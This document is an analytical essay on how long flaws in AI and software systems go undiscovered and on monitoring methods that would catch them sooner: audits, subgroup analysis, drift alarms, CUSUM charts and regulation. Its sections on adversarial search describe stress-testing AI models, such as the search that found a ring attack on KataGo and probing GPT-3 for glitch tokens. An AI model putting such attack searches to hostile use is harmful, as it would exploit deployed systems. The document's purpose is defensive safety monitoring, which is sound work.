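As far as anyone has reported, nobody knew about the glitch tokens before outsiders started looking for them. In several other cases, an insider had already seen the flaw, or a sign of it, and considered it harmless or tolerable. KataGo's developer knew that Go programs misjudged rings of stones. Carmakers knew that their systems didn't brake for crossing traffic and relied on the driver to do it. OpenAI's testers attributed their unease to tone and style, and the company later noticed its models mentioning goblins more often but wasn't alarmed.

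Most of these judgements were reasonable given the evidence available. With KataGo and Autopilot, insiders had correctly identified the weakness but underestimated how often it would matter once an opponent sought it out or drivers stopped watching the road. The discovery times in these two cases therefore largely measure how long it took to learn that a known weakness was serious. The agency's judgement about MiDAS is harder to excuse, because it had conceded in April 2014 that one finding was false and so had good reason to check others.

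Ordinary software has similar cases. *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, 2026) describes one in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. In January 2024, a kernel developer noticed that some code did not check whether certain lengths added up. The developer couldn't make the code crash but issued a fix as a precaution. A year later, a security researcher found a way around the fix.

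### Why there is no typical discovery time

The median of the eleven known discovery times in the table is about three years. The table includes only flaws that someone found and documented well, so this median isn't an estimate of how long such flaws usually stay hidden. The table has no card-fraud detectors, for example, because no card company appears to have published a dated case.

Suppose 100 flaws enter use on the same day. Forty are found after one year, another 30 after five years, and the last 30 after 20 years. The true average discovery time is 7.9 years, and the true median is five. Someone who collects cases after ten years will find only 70 flaws, with an average of 2.7 years and a median of one. This sample leaves out the flaws that take longest to find, so discovery looks much faster than it is.

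Uneven publicity can distort the figures in the opposite direction. Suppose people publish accounts of one in ten flaws found after a year, but half of those found after five years, because a long-hidden flaw makes a better story. A reader would then see 19 cases, with an average of 4.2 years and a median of five. The median is right only because the two biases happen to cancel out in this example, and the reader can't know that.

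Statisticians can partly correct for undiscovered flaws if they know how many there are. In the example, someone who knew that 30 flaws remained after ten years could record each as "more than ten years" and get the correct median of five. Statisticians call such records censored because the end date lies beyond the observation period. Nobody has such a count for AI systems. For example, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports a median of 1.2 years to a recall, but this covers only the 43 recalled devices. An unknown number of the other 860 may have serious faults that nobody has found.

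### How long software vulnerabilities last

Security researchers have much larger samples. A zero-day vulnerability is a security flaw for which the software's maker has not released a fix, often because the maker doesn't know about it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) uses a private research group's records of more than 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of such flaws. Many of the flaws were still unknown to the public, so the study could include them as censored records, which is impossible with a list of published flaws.

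Ablon and Bogart analysed 127 of the exploits. A quarter became public within about 1.5 years of the group finding the flaw, and a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. The median was 5.07 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.71 to 7.55. The average of 6.9 years is less certain, because many of the flaws were still secret when the data ended in 2016, and they had to use a statistical model to estimate how much longer those would last. They found no characteristic that reliably predicted how long an exploit would last.

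Other studies start the clock when the flaw enters the code, as discovery time does in the table of cases.

| Study | Sample | Period measured | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | 127 exploits, including undisclosed ones | Private discovery to public disclosure | 6.9 years | 5.1 years |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 5,914 fixed vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects | Entry into the code to fix | 4.1 years | 3.0 years |
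| Qu | About 124,000 fixed Linux bugs of all kinds | Entry into the code to fix | 2.1 years | 0.7 years |

The RAND figures are the longest even though they are measured from the latest starting point, when somebody has already found the flaw. This is probably partly because they include undisclosed flaws, but the samples also differ. A group that sells or uses exploits may look for flaws that others are unlikely to find, and most of Qu's bugs aren't known to be security flaws.

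Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, found that vulnerability lifetimes closely followed an exponential distribution, except among the very oldest flaws. Under this distribution, a flaw's chance of discovery in the next year doesn't depend on its age, so one that has gone unnoticed for years is no more likely to surface soon than a newer one. With an average lifetime of 1,501 days, that chance is 1 − e^(−365/1501), or about 22%. Average lifetimes ranged from 2.1 years for Chromium, the code behind the Chrome browser, to 8.7 years for the network tool Tcpdump.

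These figures cover only flaws that someone had found by the time of the study. In April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that an Anthropic model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Many of the other flaws it found were 10 or 20 years old. FFmpeg was one of the 11 projects that Alexopoulos and colleagues had studied, and its flaws had an average lifetime of 3.0 years. The newly found flaw was already more than ten years old at the time of their study, but it was left out of that average because nobody knew about it.

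The vulnerability's age depends on which starting date is used. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only when programmers reorganised the code in 2010. Anthropic's compiler bug is hard to date for the same reason, since it existed for months before another change exposed it.

The date of discovery can bias a sample too. When Qu looked only at Linux bugs fixed in 2025, the average lifetime was 2.8 years, compared with 2.1 for the full history, because the 2025 fixes included many very old bugs. The full history is biased toward shorter lifetimes because its records begin in April 2005, so a bug fixed in 2008 can't have a recorded age of four years or more.

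Discovery also seems to have become faster, though Qu's data may greatly overstate the change. Bugs introduced in 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average, and those introduced in 2022 only 0.8 years, but a bug from 2022 could have lasted at most about four years by January 2026. Qu prefers to compare the share found within a year, which rose from 0% to 69%. That comparison is fairer, but a share of exactly 0% suggests missing records. The study relies on a tag that links each fix to the change that caused the bug, and programmers may rarely have used it in 2010.

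AI tools could also make the averages misleading by clearing a backlog of old flaws, which would raise the average age of newly found flaws just as discovery is improving. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected such a rise, followed by a fall, after the spread of fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. They saw neither in Linux's memory-related vulnerabilities, possibly because each new fuzzing technique found more old flaws.

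Software vulnerabilities that last several years are common, even in code that anyone can inspect. They aren't a close match for the flaws in a neural network, though, because a network has no line of code that a researcher can date.

### What incident databases record

The largest collections of AI failures are incident databases. The AI Incident Database covers alleged harms and near-harms involving AI, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also includes events that could plausibly have led to harm. Both rely on news reports. Allmendinger and colleagues combined them with a third database and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Where both dates were known, the median delay between the start of the harm and the date in the database was 117 days, and the middle half of the delays ranged from 5 to 485 days.

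These delays are much shorter than most of the discovery times in the table of cases, but they start when the harm begins, which may be years after the flaw entered use. The databases also list events, and it's hard to say what event would represent mammography software that simply failed to help.

How long an incident takes to be reported varies with its type. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an average delay of 170 days for 75 incidents involving automated vehicles. For deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI, the median delay since 2021 was one day. A few very late reports can raise an average without changing the median, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the difference. Some difference is still plausible, because many deepfakes are made to attract attention and a car's mistake may have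 no witnesses.

Abraham and colleagues could check the database's vehicle incidents against better records, because California requires companies testing automated cars to report every collision within ten days. The monthly counts from the database and the state had a correlation of only 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 reports. Allowing for delays of up to six months did not produce a significant correlation. The database depends on media coverage, so it over-represents famous crashes and misses most minor ones.

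*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that the databases' counts are probably reasonable lower bounds for most kinds of harm, because so many harms go unreported. That seems fair, but a lower bound on counts doesn't help us estimate delays. The missing incidents are unlikely to be a random sample, and many may be missing because they are taking a long time to be discovered or reported.

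Insurers and security analysts face the same problem with computer break-ins. *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (Sangari and Dallal, 2022) gives the example of the hotel company Marriott, which had a major incident in 2014 that became public in 2018. The paper notes that reporting sometimes takes five to ten years, so counts for recent years are always incomplete. A basic correction uses the share of incidents that normally become public within a given time. If half become public within a year, and analysts know of 40 incidents from a year ago, they can estimate that there were 80. But they have to calculate that share from incidents that eventually became public, so even the corrected count will be too low because it leaves out those that never do.

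## What monitoring would have found the flaws sooner?

Someone would probably have found several of the flaws within weeks by checking a few dozen decisions, counting the right events or running the kind of search that later succeeded. No single method would have found all of them. The conclusions below about past cases are inferences, because nobody was using these methods on these systems at the time.

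### Random audits

An auditor takes a random sample of a system's decisions and establishes the right answer for each one. The sample must include cases the system did not flag, because checking only the flagged ones measures positive predictive value but not sensitivity. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes such an audit for software that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist. Radiologists would read a random selection of the images the software had called normal. Reports of harm are unlikely to be enough, because people rarely report problems with medical devices.

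An audit can be small when errors are common. In Michigan, 85% of the fraud findings that MiDAS made alone could not be upheld, so a random sample of 20 would have contained about 17 bad ones. If only 10% of the findings had been wrong, the chance of drawing at least ten bad ones in 20 would have been about one in 140,000. One examiner spending a day on each of the 20 cases could probably have exposed the problem by the end of 2013, almost two years before the agency's own review did.

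But the examiner would have had to work out the answer independently, because the agency's staff followed the same logic trees as the software. Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient-safety organisation ECRI, raised a similar doubt about medical AI, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). A hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray the software has read, but that doesn't show how often clinicians catch serious errors with a brief glance.

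Rare errors take far more checking to find. The card issuer in the earlier example missed 595 frauds among roughly a million unflagged payments in the week the new fraud began. A random sample of 10,000 of those payments would have contained about six frauds, compared with one in an ordinary week, and the issuer would have had to contact 10,000 cardholders to find them. Sampling more heavily from payments with high risk scores would normally save money, but this fraud didn't look suspicious, so the issuer would still have needed to choose part of the sample at random.

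Exposing the weakness of mammography software would have taken a comparison group, because an auditor can check whether a marked spot was cancer but not whether the radiologist would have found it anyway. When Medicare raised its payments for the software in 2002, it could have paid only randomly chosen clinics for the first year or two. Fenton's team estimated that the comparison would need 750,000 mammograms, a few percent of what American women have in a year, so the answer could have been available by about 2005.

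### Results by subgroup

Sorting results by subgroup is easiest when the relevant feature is already in the records. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, did this with a program that outlines the arteries supplying the brain. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the case in its account of monitoring 17 of the clinic's own radiology programs in daily use. The program sometimes stopped without producing an outline. Specialists then had to draw it from scratch, and the median turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44.

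The share of failures rose month after month through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5%. A long average reacts slowly. For example, 30 months at 2% followed by five months at 12% average only 3.4%. Staff reported individual failures, but each looked like a separate problem. At the annual review, the team sorted the failures by scanner and found that many came from a new type. Further sorting showed that the cause was very large images and very thin slices, which the new scanners often produced, rather than the scanner itself. The team stopped sending the program such images and began work on a new model.

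These failures were visible because no outline appeared. Wrong answers that look normal are harder to sort because someone has to identify them first. Measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points requires about 138 true cases. About five in 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have it, so finding that many cases would require screening almost 28,000 women in each subgroup.

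Breaking down results by subgroup would probably have exposed Anthropic's routing bug on its first day. If the wrong servers' answers really were 20 percentage points worse, as in the earlier example, engineers could have seen the difference by sending 200 test questions to each kind of server. The same method would have shown that pulse oximeters read too high for Black patients, and hospitals already had the blood tests needed to check. It would not have separated X-rays with chest drains from those without, because nobody had recorded the drains. Automatic searches for subgroups with poor results can suggest what to record, but an expert still has to interpret the findings.

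### Alarms for changes in inputs and outputs

When true outcomes arrive late, an operator can watch for changes in a system's inputs or outputs. The simplest check is to count how often the system runs. At the Mayo Clinic, the weekly counts for two programs fell to zero. Technicians had renamed a type of scan, so the software that distributes images no longer recognised it, and a change to the clinic's computer systems had cut off the other program. A weekly email and a control chart, which plots a count against its normal range, alerted the monitoring team to both failures. Before the clinic began systematic monitoring in 2024, it often learned of missing results from radiologists who were waiting for them.

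Another alert came when radiologists suddenly began accepting or rejecting far more results than usual from a program that measures body composition. The program was working normally, but a new user had been clicking on the wrong program's results. The mistake still deserved attention because accepted results can go into a patient's record.

More elaborate alarms compare recent images with older ones. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) tested what such alarms respond to. Each classifier represented an image internally as a list of 1,024 numbers, which its final layer combined into a score for each disease. Some changes to the list cancel out in the final layer, and the researchers made six that left every score the same to 13 decimal places. An alarm that monitored a summary of the list went off for all six, while one that monitored five disease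 scores went off for none.

They also altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring them or adding noise, and tested two classifiers on each alteration. The alarm on the list sounded 97% of the time, and the alarm on the scores 52%. The average shift in the predicted probabilities best predicted how much the predictions had worsened, measured by the squared difference between each probability and the true answer. Signals from the list predicted this no better than always guessing the average worsening. But one of them was the best predictor of a fall in AUC, so the most useful alarm depends on which kind of error matters. Both classifiers had scored poorly on these X-rays even before the changes, so the results may not hold for better classifiers.

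The same thing happens outside the laboratory. Badea and colleagues cite a study by Kore and colleagues of a large series of hospital X-rays, in which monitors of the image data detected changes while the model's overall performance stayed the same.

An alarm can also stay silent while accuracy falls. In the card-fraud example, the new fraud cut sensitivity from 90% to 60%, but the number of flagged payments rose only from 1,500 to 1,505 a week. Such a count typically varies by about 39 through chance alone. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* tries to address this problem by having several other models check each answer from a program that detects bleeding in the brain. This avoids paying radiologists to label every scan, but if the other models learned from similar images, they may make the same mistakes as the program.

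An alarm for sudden changes in a system's outputs would probably have caught Anthropic's faulty server setting within hours, because Thai characters in English answers are easy to count. It would also have gone off when Michigan's fraud cases rose to several times their usual number, although officials who saw that rise as success might have ignored the alarm. It would have missed KataGo's flaw, the glitch tokens and Autopilot's handling of crossing traffic, because those problems were present from the start and there was no change to detect.

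### Near misses and rule violations

Serious harm is often too rare to reveal a flaw early, but the events that precede it may be common. Tesla could have counted hands-off minutes on roads with crossing traffic. Uber could have replayed every time a test driver took over and counted the cases in which the software would have hit someone. Those replays would probably have revealed the problem before the fatal crash in Tempe.

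Such counts are most useful with a running alarm. A common one is the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small deviations from an expected value. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, recommends CUSUM for subtle, gradual changes. CUSUM can also detect sudden changes.

Suppose that a robotaxi fleet meets 3,000 stopped school buses a week and illegally passes one in 1,000 of them. The operator is working on that, and wants to know quickly if a software update raises the rate to five in 1,000. After each encounter, it updates a score:

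S_new = max(0, S_old + x − k)

Here x is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The constant k lies between the old violation rate, p₀, and the new one, p₁, and its best value is approximately (p₁ − p₀) / ln(p₁/p₀), which here is 0.004 / 1.609, or about 1/400. So each violation adds about 1 to the score and each clean encounter subtracts 1/400, but the score never falls below zero. At the old rate of one violation per 1,000 encounters on average, the score usually falls back to zero before the next one. The score climbs at the new rate, when a violation comes every 200 encounters on average.

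The operator picks a threshold for the alarm. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but delays detection.

| Alarm threshold | Average encounters to detect the bad update | Time to detect it | Average encounters between false alarms | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,100 | 2.6 days | 89,000 | 7 months |
| 4 | 1,500 | 3.5 days | 450,000 | 2.9 years |
| 5 | 1,900 | 4.4 days | 2.3 million | 15 years |

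With a threshold of 4, the alarm sounds after seven or eight violations on average. Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 delays the alarm by less than two days and makes false alarms about 25 times rarer. The chart detects smaller changes much more slowly. If the update only doubled the rate to two in 1,000, an alarm with a threshold of 4 would take about 17,000 encounters, or almost six weeks, to sound.

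A chart like this would probably have exposed Waymo's faulty software in September 2025, the month before its engineers found the cause, but only if someone could count the violations. A car won't log a mistake when its software wrongly determines that it can proceed. In the fault Waymo described, the car first stopped for the bus, so searching the logs for cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were flashing should have found many of the cases.

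*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) applied CUSUM charts to the sensitivity of a cancer detector, and the charts quickly detected a sharp, lasting fall. When the researchers simulated a change in the patients' age mix, sensitivity fell only slightly on one widely used dataset. Tracking sensitivity requires confirmed diagnoses, so in ordinary screening a chart would detect a fall long after the affected patients had been screened.

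### Watching hundreds of subgroups

A chart for the whole fleet can miss a failure that occurs only in one rare situation. Suppose the fleet meets a certain kind of school bus once a week and passes it illegally 95% of the time. The overall rate rises only from 1.0 to 1.3 per 1,000, and the chart with a threshold of 4 would take about 37 weeks to signal a problem. A separate chart for that kind of bus would signal one after about five weeks.

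Separate charts are much less effective for mild failures. If the operator divides the 3,000 weekly encounters equally among 300 subgroups, each has only ten a week. A rise in one subgroup from one in 1,000 to five in 1,000 would take 1,500 encounters, or almost three years, to detect.

False alarms are more frequent if the subgroups overlap. An encounter might count towards ten subgroups at once, including those for its city, the hour, the weather and the make of bus. The operator should then expect up to ten times as many false alarms, or about one every 15 weeks instead of one every 150.

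The problem is worse with ordinary statistical tests, which many organisations run every month. Suppose a hospital tests 300 subgroups for a fall in accuracy and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in each. Suppose also that accuracy has really fallen in three of them, and that the test has an 80% chance of detecting each fall. The hospital should then expect 2.4 real alarms and about 15 false ones, so only about one alarm in seven would be real.

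The hospital could require much stronger evidence by dividing the 5% threshold by 300. This nearly eliminates false alarms, but each subgroup then needs about three times as many cases to keep the same chance of detecting a real fall. Alternatively, the hospital could retest the 17 or so flagged subgroups on the next month's patients. On average, 1.9 real alarms and 0.7 false ones would remain, so nearly three in four would be real. The retest takes a month and misses some real failures. A hospital that knows which subgroups matter most can also test fewer subgroups.

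### Independent sensors and complaints

Another organisation's sensors can record failures that an AI system doesn't detect. Austin's bus cameras recorded Waymo's violations, but nobody looked for a pattern until news came from Atlanta. A monthly list of vehicle owners with several tickets would probably have put Waymo near the top by the end of September, at almost no cost.

Someone also has to count complaints, compare the count with its usual level, and pass the complaints to people who can investigate. An engineer at Anthropic who saw the number of complaints next to a list of each day's changes might have immediately explained the jump in complaints on 29 August 2025.

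Medicine is getting a channel of this kind. ECRI's network for reporting problems with medical devices now covers AI too, and ECRI asks clinicians to report any incident in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error. It investigates the reports and shares its findings with the people who submitted them. Health Data Management notes that ECRI had begun to receive reports by November 2026. The network should help with errors that a clinician can see, but it would not have helped much with mammography software.

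### Continuing adversarial search

The search that found the ring attack on KataGo took 2,223 GPU-days. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $107,000, which is a lot for a volunteer project but not for a large company. A similar search in 2020 or 2021 would probably have succeeded, because the final attacker also beat versions of KataGo from much earlier in its training. Starting the search from ring positions like those Wu had already tested might have made it much cheaper.

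OpenAI could have found the glitch tokens before releasing GPT-3 by asking the model to repeat each of its 50,257 tokens, which takes less than an hour and a half at ten requests a second. Cruise's engineers could have used a simulator to vary where people and vehicles ended up after a collision. Such a search might have put a person under the car, but only if the simulator allowed for it.

Developers need to search for flaws repeatedly, because new versions can have new flaws and attackers learn from each repair. A developer could set aside part of each release's computing budget for the search and hire people who had no part in building the system to do it, although the total cost would be open-ended.

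### A fresh test after each repair

A repair should be tested on cases that its designers have not seen. The useful test of KataGo's first repair was against a retrained attacker, not the original one.

For Waymo, a fresh test would have covered every reason a car might drive past a stopped school bus, not only the fault engineers had just fixed. One of those reasons was a wrong answer from a remote assistant. Waymo could have shown its assistants 300 recorded scenes with school buses and counted the mistakes. If the assistants were wrong one time in 100, Waymo would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

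The four-hour test in an Austin car park could not have shown that failures were rare enough. By the rule of three, even 200 approaches without a mistake would have left an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate, three times the bad rate in the school-bus example. The fleet's own encounters provide much stronger evidence, because 3,000 without a violation, or one week of driving in that example, would have lowered the bound to 0.1%.

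Tesla could have tested whether its Autopilot update made drivers more attentive by updating a random half of the recalled cars a month early and comparing how long drivers in each group went without touching the wheel.

### Crash reports in the United States

Regulators require some monitoring, mostly of harm that has already happened. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has applied to companies with driving automation since 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. They must report a crash within five days if the automation was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it, and if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For driverless systems, the five-day rule also covers crashes after which a vehicle had to be towed, and companies report lesser crashes monthly. The previous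 version required some reports within one day, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A company therefore doesn't have to report that its robotaxi passed a school bus if it hit nobody. NHTSA can still investigate such incidents, as it did in Waymo's case, but it has to learn of them some other way. The order also doesn't require companies to report a fleet's total mileage, so crash rates can't be calculated from the reports alone. It covers only crashes the company knows about, so a carmaker whose vehicles send back little data will have fewer crashes to report than one that monitors its vehicles closely. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticised the amendment for dropping some reports and doing little about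 under-reporting.

NHTSA has begun to look beyond crashes. In July 2026 its head told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A week later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the government was developing requirements for how such cars behave on the road. An entry in the Office of Management and Budget's list of planned federal rules describes repeatable tests of driving skills and metrics to predict and track safety. The process would start with a request for public comment, so binding requirements may take some time.

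### Medical devices and the EU AI Act

The FDA is still working out how to measure how well AI devices perform in use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledged that developers mostly evaluate these devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict how they will behave in changing conditions. The FDA asked hospitals and companies what they monitor, what triggers a closer look and how they respond, but said the request was neither guidance nor a change in policy. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

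A year later, the FDA's main guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use is still a draft. The agency published the draft in January 2025 and has made finishing it a priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). In August 2026 it asked for views on generative AI devices, including how to monitor them after sale (FDA, 2026). On 3 December ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in practice. Schabacker had said in November that ECRI was looking for hospitals to help develop the method, but gave no timetable.

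The EU's AI Act goes further and will require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the systems are in use. But an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products, which include many medical devices. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the delay to a wish to have technical standards ready first.

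Even then, the Act may not cover all cases like these. Its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a system like MiDAS in Europe might fall outside it. Fraud detection by banks is also exempt from the high-risk category that covers credit scoring.

### Cost

Monitoring takes skilled staff, and many hospitals have few available. The Mayo Clinic's account has 24 authors. The clinic also built its own programs, so it could read their logs and change how they received images. A small hospital that buys a finished product may not be able to do either. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 simulation study, describes current monitoring in radiology as mostly manual and ad hoc, with methods such as informal feedback and occasional audits.

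The American Hospital Association wrote its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health-care organisations. The association asked the FDA to focus on higher-risk devices and to address hospitals' lack of resources, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*. The Paragon Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) similarly proposes extra surveillance only for devices whose output is unpredictable and could seriously harm patients, leaving the rest to the existing safety rules.

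It is sensible to focus monitoring on the riskiest systems, but predictability is a poor reason to leave a system unmonitored. MiDAS applied fixed rules and was entirely predictable, yet it was consistently wrong, and a fixed-rule program in a hospital could be too. A small random audit takes little work and would catch such errors. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* points to a precedent for continuing checks in the US quality programme for mammography, which already conducts ongoing reviews of each clinic's equipment, staff and images.

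### Privacy

Comparing results by race or nationality requires keeping data on them, and the Dutch tax authority's misuse of nationality data shows why people object to that. But without the data, nobody can measure the unequal errors. Privacy rules can also make bugs harder to trace. Anthropic's engineers had trouble tracing theirs partly because such rules kept them from reading users' conversations.

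One answer is to give such data only to auditors, not to the system that makes decisions. The EU's July 2026 amendment widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Federated monitoring, the approach in the FAMOS study, lets each hospital keep its patients' records and share only summaries. With either approach, a published error rate for a very small subgroup could still reveal what happened to a particular patient.

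### Alarm fatigue

People stop responding to alarms that are usually false, as Axelsson expected security officers to do. A hospital that installed the more sensitive of the two alarms in the X-ray experiment would get an alert for almost every change in its images, whether or not the change affected a diagnosis.

An operator can choose the alarm threshold based on how many alarms its staff can investigate. If they can handle one false alarm every few months, the school-bus chart needs a threshold of 3, and it still detects the bad update in under three days. Less certain signals can wait for a weekly or annual review, as many did at the Mayo Clinic.

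Someone also needs the power to act on an alarm. Schabacker advised hospitals to decide, before installing a tool, who can override it, who can suspend it across a whole unit, and who can declare it safe to use again.
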